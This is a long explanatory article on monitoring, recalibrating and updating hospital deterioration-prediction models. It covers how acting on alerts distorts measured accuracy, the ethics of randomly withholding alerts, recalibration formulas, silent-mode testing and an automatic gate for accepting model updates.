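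During the investigation, staff need to know whether they can still use the tool. Control Tower's team used four colours for its messages to clinicians. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the display. Yellow meant possible problems, such as scores that were a day old, and staff could decide how far to rely on them. Red meant a serious fault, such as a completely missing input, and staff had to stop using the tool until the team had fixed it.

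The team also sorted faults into technical failures, shifts with a known cause, unexplained shifts and measured losses of performance. Unexplained shifts are the hardest to handle, because the hospital has to decide how long to look for a cause while staff keep using the scores. Reading the records of patients the tool recently missed is probably the best use of that time, since it may reveal the cause and will at least show whether anyone is coming to harm. Faust recommends retraining when a loss of performance is significant and sustained and the team has ruled out errors in the data feed.

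## Why does acting on a forecast distort the measurement of its accuracy?

When a forecast prompts the response team to act and the team rescues the patient, the forecast counts as a false alarm. This effect, called confounding by intervention, means that a drop in measured accuracy can be a sign that the tool is working.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hospital stays, 60 patients would deteriorate if nobody responded to the tool. The tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60, and responding to the flags prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

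| | Nobody responds | Response prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, stay well | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stay well | 880 | 880 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% (40 / 60) | 50% (20 / 40) |

The model and each patient's score are the same in both columns, but the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.71 if we treat the flag as a score with two values. The cancer service mentioned earlier allowed a fall of no more than 0.10, so under its rule a hospital would come close to withdrawing this tool because it prevented 20 deteriorations.

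More generally, if S is the sensitivity without a response and the response prevents a share e of the events among flagged patients:

measured positive predictive value = true value × (1 − e)

measured sensitivity = S × (1 − e) / (1 − S × e)

A hospital could reverse these formulas if it knew e, but it usually doesn't. Suppose that at a second hospital only 40 patients would have deteriorated, the tool flagged 20 of them along with 80 others, and the response prevented none of the deteriorations. Its four counts would match the right-hand column, so its monitoring data would be identical to those of the first hospital, which has a better tool and an effective team.

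The figures can also improve when care gets worse. If the team responds more slowly and prevents only a quarter of the 40 events, ten more patients deteriorate, but positive predictive value rises to 30% and sensitivity to 60%.

Acting on a forecast distorts the number of missed patients less than it distorts measured sensitivity. The number is 20 in every version of the example because the response never reached those patients. This is a good reason to base a CUSUM chart on missed patients instead. Acting on forecasts can still affect the count, since a team that spends its time on flagged patients may neglect the others.

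Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and its intervention are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They doubt that refitting the model is always the best response.

### What a retrained model learns

Suppose that the 100 flagged patients look alike, with fast breathing and falling oxygen levels, and that the hospital sends an alert at a predicted risk of 30%. The original model gave these patients a risk of 40%. In the new records, only 20 of the 100 deteriorated, so a model retrained on them gives such patients a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold. Staff therefore get no alert and don't come, and 60 patients deteriorate instead of 40.

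The retrained model's 20% risk estimate is correct for patients like these as long as someone responds to an alert about them. But the model has no input for the response, so it links the good outcomes to the patients' own characteristics.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the process with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They divided intensive care data into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and applied it to the next. For a chosen share of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival. They then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

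Specificity fell 39%, from 0.44 to 0.27, after one round of retraining, even when the simulated response prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the range in the published version of the study as 9% to 39%.

The upper figure comes from a single round, and the average loss across all rounds at the same 5% rate was 20%. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk, and that these patients would die. In 1,000 admissions with 100 deaths, using a model with 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity would prevent four or five deaths and cause about four through neglect. Deaths among people who looked healthy are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths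 has to flag many more patients. Neglect may therefore explain a good part of the lost specificity. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, which is plausible, but their main figures include its effect.

One tool can also distort the data used to build another. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts led to successful treatment, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The people building the new model might not know that the kidney model existed. A hospital that runs separate tools for sepsis and deterioration should expect some of the same effect.

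Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections. They added an input that recorded whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction about the patient, but models tended to rely on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. They also excluded patients whose predictions staff had acted on. Neither correction restored the specificity lost when a model was retrained, and at high rates of intervention neither noticeably helped the new model for predicting death.

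The central example suggests why removing flagged patients from the training data can fail. Without the 100 flagged patients, the data contain 900 stays and 20 deteriorations, all of which the old model missed. A new model would therefore be trained on very few patients who were obviously ill.

Both corrections also depend on knowing which predictions staff acted on. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Hospitals that already log each alert, the reviewer's decision and the time of the response have most of the data they need.

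### Forecasts that confirm themselves

The opposite distortion occurs when a forecast of a poor outcome leads to less treatment. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and switch from curative to palliative care. The patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the hospital's records.

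A simulation of this effect used 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. It started with a model that wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors, changed those patients' outcomes to death in the data, and updated the model on the altered data. With each update the false-positive rate rose, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it placed more survivors above the threshold. Refitting the model on only the most recent year of data, which is often good advice when a hospital's data are changing, was one of the worst ways to update it.

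Adam and colleagues call this simulation a worst-case analysis, and the effect was weaker when the simulated clinicians followed the model less often. In 1,000 stays with 100 deaths, a false-positive rate of 20% means the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900 patients who would otherwise survive. If all 180 died, deaths would nearly triple, from 100 to 280, and any hospital would notice. A hospital with only a few such deaths a year would have much more trouble finding them. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) later warned more generally, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

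A forecast can confirm itself even if nobody updates the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment near the end of life, so it gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

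An invented example shows how acting on a forecast can raise its measured accuracy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.65. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so the increase would appear in the monitoring report as an improvement in the model.

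When a hospital acts on forecasts, a rise or fall in the AUROC can indicate either benefit or harm, depending on who was treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with two groups of patients and an earlier policy that treated everybody alike. If nobody received the treatment before and the hospital now treats high-risk patients, a fall in the AUROC indicates benefit and a rise indicates harm. If everyone received it before and the hospital now restricts it to high-risk patients, the meanings are reversed. This rule assumes that the mix of patients has stayed the same, and a fall may also just be drift. Deterioration tools fit the first scenario better than the second, but only loosely, because ward staff were already calling for help for many of these high-risk patients.

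They also show that if a model was well calibrated before launch and still is afterwards, then either the hospital treats the same patients as before or the change in treatment made no difference to outcomes. Perfect calibration year after year may therefore mean that a hospital's alerts don't work. In the central example, the 100 flagged patients had a predicted risk of 40%. If 40 of them still deteriorate after launch, the response has not reduced the number who deteriorate.

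This reasoning applies only to outcomes that an alert cannot cause directly, such as death. The Deterioration Index also predicts intensive care transfers and rapid response calls, which an alert can cause. Suppose the team prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations in the example but also moves 20 of the other flagged patients to intensive care as a precaution. The hospital then records 40 events among the 100 flagged patients and 20 among the unflagged patients. Positive predictive value is 40% and sensitivity is 67%, the same as if nobody had responded. The rise in unplanned transfers in the CONCERN trial suggests that this could happen in practice, although some of those transfers were probably necessary.

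### Clinicians' suspicion in the data

Human judgement affects the records even before a hospital launches a tool. Models such as BEACON can detect a doctor's suspicion from the tests she orders, so their predictions partly reflect her judgement.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, where an evaluation uses information that was not available at the time of the prediction. Here the order is already in the record when the model runs, so a check for leakage finds nothing wrong. But hospitals often want a warning before anyone suspects a problem, when there is no order for the model to use.

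Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the early version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.62 when researchers used all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. An updated version's AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 with all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.80–0.90 when evaluators stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

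The drop in accuracy when the data are cut off earlier does not measure how much of the accuracy came from clinicians. The earlier cutoff also changes which patients remain in the analysis and how many of them go on to have the outcome. It leaves some of the clinicians' influence in place, since a worried nurse may check a patient more often for hours before anyone orders a test.

Hospital decisions and bed shortages can also distort outcome labels. Patients move to intensive care only if a clinician decides to transfer them and a bed is free. When the unit is full, patients who would otherwise have been transferred stay on the ward, and the hospital may count them as not having deteriorated. A model trained on transfers therefore partly predicts the hospital's decisions, and it may be less accurate at a hospital that makes them differently.

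Yang and colleagues propose an independent reference for developers who claim that a tool recognises a change before staff do. Reviewers would see only the record as it stood at a given moment, such as 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected recovery. They would not know the model's score or what happened next. Because this takes a lot of expert time, Yang and colleagues suggest limiting it to a sample.

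After launch, the two problems can combine. A BEACON alarm may help raise the patient's next score by prompting a lactate test, even if the result is normal.

The CONCERN trial suggests that a score that depends on clinicians' suspicion can still be useful, because it makes one person's worry visible to the whole team. But such a tool will probably work poorly for monitoring patients whom no nurse has time to observe.

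### Measuring accuracy without the response

To measure the tool's accuracy, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the alert. The simplest way is to run the model in silent mode before launch, with its scores hidden from staff, and compare those scores with outcomes under ordinary care. In the example, this would give the left-hand column of the table. Silent mode delays alerts that might have helped some patients, and the delay has to be fairly long because 60 deteriorations still leave a wide 95% interval for sensitivity, about 55% to 79%.

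The result also becomes outdated as patients and practice change, and the hospital can't easily get a new one once staff are using the tool. Running a new version silently beside the old one does not solve this, because staff respond only to the old version's flags, which makes the new version look more accurate when it flags different patients. Suppose the new version also flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60 who would deteriorate, but the old version flags only 20 of those 40. Staff respond to those 20 and prevent 10 events, while nobody responds to the other 20. The new version's measured sensitivity is then 75% (30 of the 40 recorded events) and the old version's is 50%, though they are equally accurate.

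The hospital could instead stop responding to the forecasts for a while. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that the hospital would then have to furlough the response team or find it other work. A randomised trial avoids this because the team stays as busy as before.

Randomly withholding a small share of alerts turns routine use into such a trial. If the software withholds one alert in five, 20 of the 100 flagged patients get ordinary care, and about 8 of them deteriorate. The positive predictive value is 40%, and the hospital can estimate that 40 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without a response. Another 20 patients deteriorated without being flagged, so the sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The method assumes that staff treat patients without an alert as they would if the tool did not exist,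 which becomes less likely as they come to rely on it.

Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold does not require a hospital to withhold any alerts. Stanford used this method to estimate the effect of its alert, and a hospital can use such an estimate to correct its accuracy figures. If 20% of patients just below the threshold deteriorate but only 12% of those just above it do, the response appears to prevent about 40% of events. Dividing the measured positive predictive value of 20% by 0.6, the share of events that still occur, gives 33%. The true value in the central example is 40%, so the correction removes most of the error.

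Comparing patients who score just below and just above an escalation threshold measures the effect of escalation only near that threshold, and this differs from the average effect. The sickest patients may benefit more than borderline ones, or may be beyond help, and the hospital cannot tell which from data near the threshold. If the threshold is 65, the comparison also fails when staff can see a score of 64 and respond as if it were 65, or when another protocol starts at the same score.

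Causal adjustment can be used to estimate, from ordinary records, how accurate a forecast would have been if nobody had acted on it. A common version, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. It works only if some patients at every level of risk go untreated. Chen and colleagues note that it therefore can't be used where a fixed threshold decides who gets the intervention, because every patient above the threshold is treated.

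Staff do not always respond to a flag. At Stanford, they did not document the agreed workflow for about 30% of flagged patients. Such patients are a biased comparison group because staff have reasons for not responding. If staff mostly skip patients who look well, perhaps only 3 of 30 such patients deteriorate, and a hospital that looked at them alone would conclude that the tool's positive predictive value is 10%. Statistical adjustment can correct this only if the record contains what staff saw when they decided not to act.

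Lenert and colleagues want developers to build the intervention into the model, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk with and without treatment. Such a model would be more useful than a plain risk score for deciding whom to visit, but it depends on the same assumptions about why some patients received treatment, unless the training data come from a trial.

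### Using both halves of a trial

In a randomised trial, the control group gives an unbiased measure of accuracy, but evaluators usually ignore the treated group. Chen and colleagues propose a method called nuisance parameter weighting that uses both groups.

A simple average of the AUROC from the two groups is biased towards models that give high scores to patients whom treatment cannot help. For example, two models might each flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment can rescue 20 of the 40 flagged by the first model, but none of those flagged by the second. With alerts switched on, the first model's positive predictive value is 20% and the second's is 40%. A hospital that chose between them on measured accuracy would pick the second model, even though its alerts save no patients.

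The new method estimates what the treated patients' outcomes would have been without treatment, in two ways. One uses the control group to learn each patient's untreated risk. A treated patient with a risk of 40% then counts as 0.4 of a deterioration and 0.6 of a non-deterioration, whatever actually happened to her. The other starts from her actual outcome and corrects it for the estimated effect of treatment. If the response lowers her risk by 20 percentage points and she stays well, she counts as 0.2 of a deterioration. The researchers average the two resulting AUROCs and then combine the average with the control group's own figure:

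AUROC = (1 − π) × control group's AUROC + π × reweighted AUROC of the treated group

where π is the share of patients who received the intervention. In tests on synthetic and real data, they report, the method chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

The gain depends on good estimates of untreated risk and of the treatment's effect, and a small trial may provide neither. The first kind of weighting is also partly circular, because it partly grades one model against another. If both models underestimate risk in the same patients, the evaluation may miss the error. One of the real datasets concerned antibiotic resistance in urinary infections, so the method still needs to be tested on ward deterioration. It also requires a randomised control group, so a hospital using it could withhold fewer alerts but would still have to withhold some.

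### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

To measure positive predictive value to within 10 percentage points, the hospital in the central example needs to withhold about 92 alerts. Without a response, 40% of those patients deteriorate instead of 20%, so withholding the alerts leads to about 18 additional deteriorations. These patients bear the whole risk, and most of the benefit goes to people admitted later.

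Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept randomised decisions, because two similar patients might get different predictions and staff would stop trusting the model. This objection has some force when alerts are withheld patient by patient, since a nurse who learns that an alert about her patient was deliberately withheld may reasonably doubt the software whenever it gives no alert. But the CONCERN and SCREEN trials hid scores or alerts from staff on randomly chosen units, so hospitals will accept randomisation in some forms. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises caregivers the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use.

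The case for withholding some alerts is that they might not help. The figure of 18 deteriorations holds only if the response to an alert is effective, and a hospital that has just installed a tool does not know whether it is. The response might do nothing, or it might draw nurses away from sicker patients. Patients whose alerts are withheld still receive ordinary care, including scheduled observations and visits requested by worried staff or relatives. Without a comparison, a useless or harmful tool could stay in use for years, putting more patients at risk than a trial of a few months would.

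The argument for withholding alerts weakens as evidence accumulates. Once a good trial has found fewer deaths with an alert, it is very hard to defend withholding it from patients like those in the trial just to keep a dashboard accurate. The hospital should then rely on counts of missed patients and on comparisons of patients just above and below the alert threshold, and accept a rougher estimate of accuracy.

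Some randomized designs withhold little or no care from patients. If a hospital cannot train every ward at once, it can choose the order at random, as SCREEN did, and use the wards still waiting for training as a comparison. If the team can answer only 70 of 100 alerts, choosing at random among patients with similar scores is at least as fair as answering whichever alerts come first. A hospital could also send extra alerts for a random half of the patients just below its threshold. This would use staff time, but it would let the hospital measure the effect of responding to borderline patients while everyone who would normally get an alert still gets one.

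Any hospital that withholds alerts should get an ethics committee's approval for the plan, limit it to a fixed period and set a rule for stopping early. It should also tell staff that some alerts are missing, even though they may then watch all their patients more closely, which would make the measurement less exact.

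## When should a model be recalibrated, retrained or replaced?

A hospital should usually make the smallest change that corrects the fault it has found, because larger changes need more data and testing. The table lists the options from least to most change. Recalibration covers the two adjustments to the intercept and slope, which correct the predicted probabilities without changing what the model has learned about its inputs. Refitting, often called retraining, makes the model relearn how to use those inputs.

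| Change | Fault it corrects | Data it needs | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Missing, late or mislabelled inputs | Error logs and a sample of records | Scores jump when correct values return |
| Move the alert threshold | Too many or too few alerts, though the model still ranks patients well | Recent scores, and outcomes to count the misses | More missed patients or more false alarms |
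| Adjust the intercept | Risks too high or too low for everyone | Enough recent events to estimate one number | Alerts vanish or multiply if the threshold stays the same |
| Adjust intercept and slope | Risks also too extreme or too modest | More events, across a wide range of scores | A few unusual patients distort the slope |
| Refit | Inputs no longer relate to the outcome as they did | Enough events to estimate a weight for every input | The model learns chance patterns and the effects of past responses |
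| Replace | Unsuitable inputs or outcome, or a clearly better tool exists | A full local evaluation, as for a first launch | Unfamiliar failures |
| Retire | No benefit to patients, or no safe repair | Evidence on outcomes and workload | Staff who relied on the tool miss patients it used to flag |

*Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of cancer prediction, similarly recommends recalibrating a model when it still ranks patients well, and re-estimating the inputs' effects only when those effects differ substantially from the ones the model learned.

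A hospital can usually change a commercial tool's threshold itself, but only the vendor can refit the model. The hospital can also recalibrate the scores if its record system allows it to convert each one with a formula outside the model.

### Adjusting the predicted risks

Logistic recalibration converts an old risk into a new one on the log-odds scale:

ln[p_new / (1 − p_new)] = a + b × ln[p_old / (1 − p_old)]

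Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. Analysts estimate both from recent patients by fitting the same line they use to check calibration. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions stay the same. To adjust only the intercept, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate a.

Suppose a tool's average predicted risk is 8%, but only 4% of patients deteriorate. The log-odds of 8% are −2.44 and those of 4% are −3.18, so the correction is about −0.74. A patient scored at 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the correction lowers to −1.58, or a risk of 17%.

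The intercept correction lowers every patient's score without changing their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. But if the alert threshold stays at 20%, this patient no longer triggers an alert, and neither does anyone else whose old score was between 20% and 34%. To keep alerting for the same patients, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to about 11%.

The right threshold depends on why the hospital chose 20%. If it judged a visit worthwhile only for patients with at least a 20% risk, the threshold should stay the same. If it chose 20% because that produced a manageable 12 alerts per 100 stays, the threshold should change with the scores to keep the alert rate about the same.

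The correction is also imprecise. If the 4% comes from 40 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the shift is about −1.07 to −0.41. The patient's corrected risk could then be anywhere from 13% to 22%, so one month's data is not enough to determine whether she should trigger an alert.

### Why did the rate fall?

The same gap between a predicted deterioration rate of 8% and an observed rate of 4% can call for opposite decisions. Suppose the tool gives 800 patients a 2.5% risk of deterioration and 200 patients a 30% risk. It predicts 80 deteriorations, and 40 occur.

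| | Predicted | Observed, if patients are healthier | Observed, if the response works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 patients scored 2.5% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 patients scored 30% | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 40 |

An intercept correction depends only on the total, so it is the same in both cases. The exact shift for these patients is −0.84, slightly larger than the approximation. It lowers the 30% scores to 16%, which is below the 20% threshold, so all 200 alerts stop.

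The correction may be reasonable if the patients are healthier, since only about 15% of the high-scoring group now deteriorate. But if the response was preventing deterioration, the correction removes useful alerts, as retraining did in the earlier example of confounding by intervention. Once the visits stop, 60 of the 200 patients deteriorate instead of 20.

Patients below the threshold never triggered an alert, so they help to distinguish the two cases. If they deteriorate as often as predicted, the response to alerts probably explains most of the fall. If their rate has halved too, the patients or their ordinary care have probably changed. Both may have happened, and the comparison can mislead if ward staff now watch low-scoring patients less closely than before. A hospital should still make this comparison before any intercept correction, since it needs no new data.

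### What a refit changes

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested, in Chinese patients, models that predict heart and lung complications after lung surgery, and updated one of them in three ways.

The first update lowered the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119 and left the inputs' weights unchanged. The second also multiplied all the weights by about 1.34, which spread the predictions further apart. The third re-estimated each weight separately. The weight for chronic kidney disease rose from 0.152 to 1.543, so the disease multiplied the predicted odds of complications by 4.7 instead of 1.2. The weight for thoracotomy (surgery through a large opening in the chest) fell from 0.497 to −0.917, so open surgery lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.

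That is hard to believe as a medical fact, and it may reflect chance or how these surgeons chose patients for open operations. All three updates produced adequate calibration, and the refit raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703 (interval 0.644 to 0.762). *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports no clear gain in ranking from the refit, so the intercept correction would have been the safer choice.

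Refitting a model takes far more data than recalibrating it. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per input. A model with 16 inputs would then need 160 deteriorations, which would take four months to collect at 40 a month. Many statisticians consider this rule too lenient.

Refitting on recent patients can also cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at recognising conditions that were common in its old data but rare in the new. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, describes precautions such as mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model or freezing its most important parts. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, instead kept a model trained on old data, trained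 a second on new data and used logistic regression to combine their predictions.

Replacing a model makes most sense when its design is at fault, for instance if it predicts transfers to intensive care but the hospital wants earlier warnings. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that updating is generally better than building a new model, because a new model discards historical data and previous research. This argument is weaker for a commercial tool whose development data the hospital has never seen.

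A hospital could also reasonably retire a complex model and return to a simple points system if the points system does as well on local patients, as one did in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues. The hospital would need to warn staff well in advance and watch for patients whom staff had been relying on the software to monitor.

### On a schedule or after an alarm?

Some developers update their models on a fixed schedule. QRISK, a British calculator of heart disease and stroke risk, is updated every year. Twice a year, the American College of Surgeons retrains the model it uses to compare hospitals' surgical quality.

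Updating a model on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, but the updates can come too late or change a model that was working. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, became outdated in a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and observed mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The intercept correction needed to bring predictions in line with observed mortality went from about −0.33 to about −1.05, so a single early correction would not have been enough.

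Updating a model unnecessarily can also worsen its calibration. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated several updating schedules. When the event rate stayed constant, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone, because each update added some random error. When the rate changed, the model without updates drifted, and the updating methods did better. The choice of method seems to have mattered less than the decision to update. In the scenario with a falling rate, the methods' calibration intercepts were within 0.02 of the best.

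Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University have developed a way to update a model only when its calibration declines. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes common strategies for updating on a schedule as inefficient and sometimes harmful. The university is describing its own researchers' work, but the simulation supports its account.

The group's system chooses when to update and how to update in separate steps. A calibration curve shifts a little as each new outcome arrives, so it reflects recent performance. A drift detector called Adwin (adaptive windowing) tracks the errors and raises an alarm only if they grow. It also identifies which recent patients represent the new situation, and the system uses their data for the update.

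*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) describes a statistical test for selecting the update. The test is designed to balance simplicity against accuracy and to allow for uncertainty when there are few patients, so with little data it should favour a small correction even if a larger one looks slightly better.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested the system on records of surgery at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then monitored them over 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023. The options were to keep the model, adjust the intercept, adjust the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible calibration curve. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model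 four times and the readmission model six times. Annual updating would have changed each model about ten times.

An earlier application concerned kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice over six years, and achieved better calibration than the alternatives, including retraining every year.

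These results come from past records, in which the new predictions could not influence care. On a ward where staff act on a high score and prevent a deterioration, the same system could count that score as an overprediction and automatically lower future scores. The system also needs many outcomes, and the surgical mortality model had about 130 deaths a month, more than three times the 40 deteriorations in the running example.

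*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt thesis, found calibration drift in every type of model it tested but concluded that regression models (the Deterioration Index is one) need more frequent evaluation and updating than machine-learning models.

For most hospitals, it makes sense to review the model on a schedule and change it only if the evidence supports a change. A review every three or six months would catch slow declines in performance that never trigger an alarm, and an alarm could bring the next review forward. When conditions change quickly, the hospital can schedule reviews by the number of new patients instead. During New York's first wave of Covid-19, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients each time 500 more arrived, and updated the models only if the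 error passed a set limit.

### Testing the new version

The hospital should first test a candidate model on patients admitted after its training data end. If it instead tests on a random tenth of patients held out from the training months, the circulating viruses, laboratory methods and staffing will be the same as in the training data, and the candidate will look better than it is likely to be next winter. The hospital should also score the current version on the same later patients, so that it doesn't mistake a month of easily predicted cases for a better model.

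The candidate should then run in silent mode beside the current version. This can expose faults that don't show up in past records, such as an input that reaches the archive promptly but reaches the live model an hour late. It also shows how many alerts the response team would get by ward and hour, which matters because an acceptable monthly total could still include ten alerts at shift change.

Totals can hide large differences in which patients the two versions flag. In this invented comparison, 40 of 1,000 patients deteriorate.

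| | Patients | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 90 | 20 |
| Only the current version flags | 30 | 4 |
| Only the candidate flags | 20 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 860 | 10 |

The candidate raises 110 alerts instead of 120, and its sensitivity is 65% instead of 60%. But the two versions classify only 50 patients differently, and the apparent gain in sensitivity depends on the ten of them who deteriorated. The candidate flagged six of those ten and the current version flagged the other four. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would flag at least six of the ten 38% of the time. To confirm a real difference of this size, the hospital would need about 190 deteriorating patients on whom the versions disagree, which would take 19 months at this rate.

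The comparison may also be biased towards the candidate, because staff responded only to the current version's flags. If their responses prevented half the deteriorations among the 30 patients flagged only by the current version, eight of those patients would have deteriorated without a response, and the current version would be the better one. Among patients who would lose an alert under the candidate, clinicians should read the records of everyone who deteriorated and a sample of those who stayed well, looking for signs that the alert had helped.

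Subgroup results need the same attention, because a correction based on the average can harm a minority. Suppose a tool predicts an 8% risk for each of 900 men and 100 women, and 32 men and 8 women deteriorate. The overall rate is 4%, so an intercept correction lowers everyone's predicted risk to 4%. This is close to the men's actual rate of 3.6%, but half the women's actual rate of 8%, which the tool predicted correctly before the update. In the surgical study, Davis and colleagues found that updates based on the whole population sometimes narrowed the gaps in performance between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes left them unchanged.

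The hospital should write down its acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. It might require that sensitivity fall by no more than five percentage points, that there be no more than 12 alerts per 100 stays, and that performance in any large subgroup fall by no more than a stated amount. For small subgroups, reading individual cases is more informative than a strict limit.

The limits should also cover the period after launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that each update have a documented version, a responsible approver, an audit trail and a plan for rolling back to the previous version. When it rolls back, the hospital must restore the old threshold along with the old model, because a 20% score may mean something different in each version.

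### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

A developer who tries many candidate updates and keeps the one with the best score will probably keep one that was partly lucky. If the developer then tests it on the same data, the luck will look like improvement. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, preprint, October 2026) proposes an automatic rule for rejecting such updates.

The standard version uses 630 patient or other records to train the basic models and another 1,800 to choose and evaluate an update. The program divides the 1,800 into three parts. It picks the best of 173 candidates on two parts, tests that candidate on the third, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain might vary. An update passes the gate only if the fifth percentile of the gain is above 0.005, or half a percentage point on most measures. Finally, the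 program uses all 1,800 records to choose the version to deploy.

Sunaryono scored accepted updates on records set aside at the start and counted an update as a false improvement if it did no better on them than the current model. Across 11 new datasets, 1.1% of the updates accepted by BRIDGE were false improvements, compared with 19.1% for a naive rule that accepts any gain on the data used to choose the update. Most of the naive rule's mistakes involved small gains. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, between 38% and 64% of the updates the rule accepted were false improvements, depending on the collection of data.

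The clinical part used 12 tasks from six sources, including mammograms, an HIV trial, two US health surveys, Mexican Covid-19 patients and intensive care admissions. The measure was net benefit, which here counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. False improvements made up 20.0% of the updates accepted under the naive rule and none of the 1,199 accepted under BRIDGE. But all the naive rule's false improvements came from the two US health surveys, and the reduction was not statistically significant across the six sources (p = 0.17). It was significant when the analysis treated the 12 tasks as separate units, but tasks from the same survey share respondents, so the six-source result is more reliable.

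Workload is a bigger concern for hospitals. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 correct flags and 197 false ones. This is a clear gain by the study's measure. But a response team sized for 98 calls could not answer 386, so the gate cannot replace a separate limit on alert volume. Part of the gain also came from a starting threshold that was easy to correct. The current models flagged patients only above 50% risk, while the clinical measure assumed that action was worthwhile at 20%, so lowering the threshold alone could count as an improvement.

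Because it is more cautious, the gate also accepted fewer useful updates on the 11 new datasets, about 25 per 100 decisions compared with about 60 under the naive rule. An update counted as useful if it gained more than half a point on the reserved records. Simpler methods that used separate data to choose and judge updates had similarly low rates of false improvement, although reserving a single test set yielded fewer useful updates than BRIDGE did. A hospital can therefore get much of the protection against false improvement by withholding one set of patient records from whoever chooses the update.

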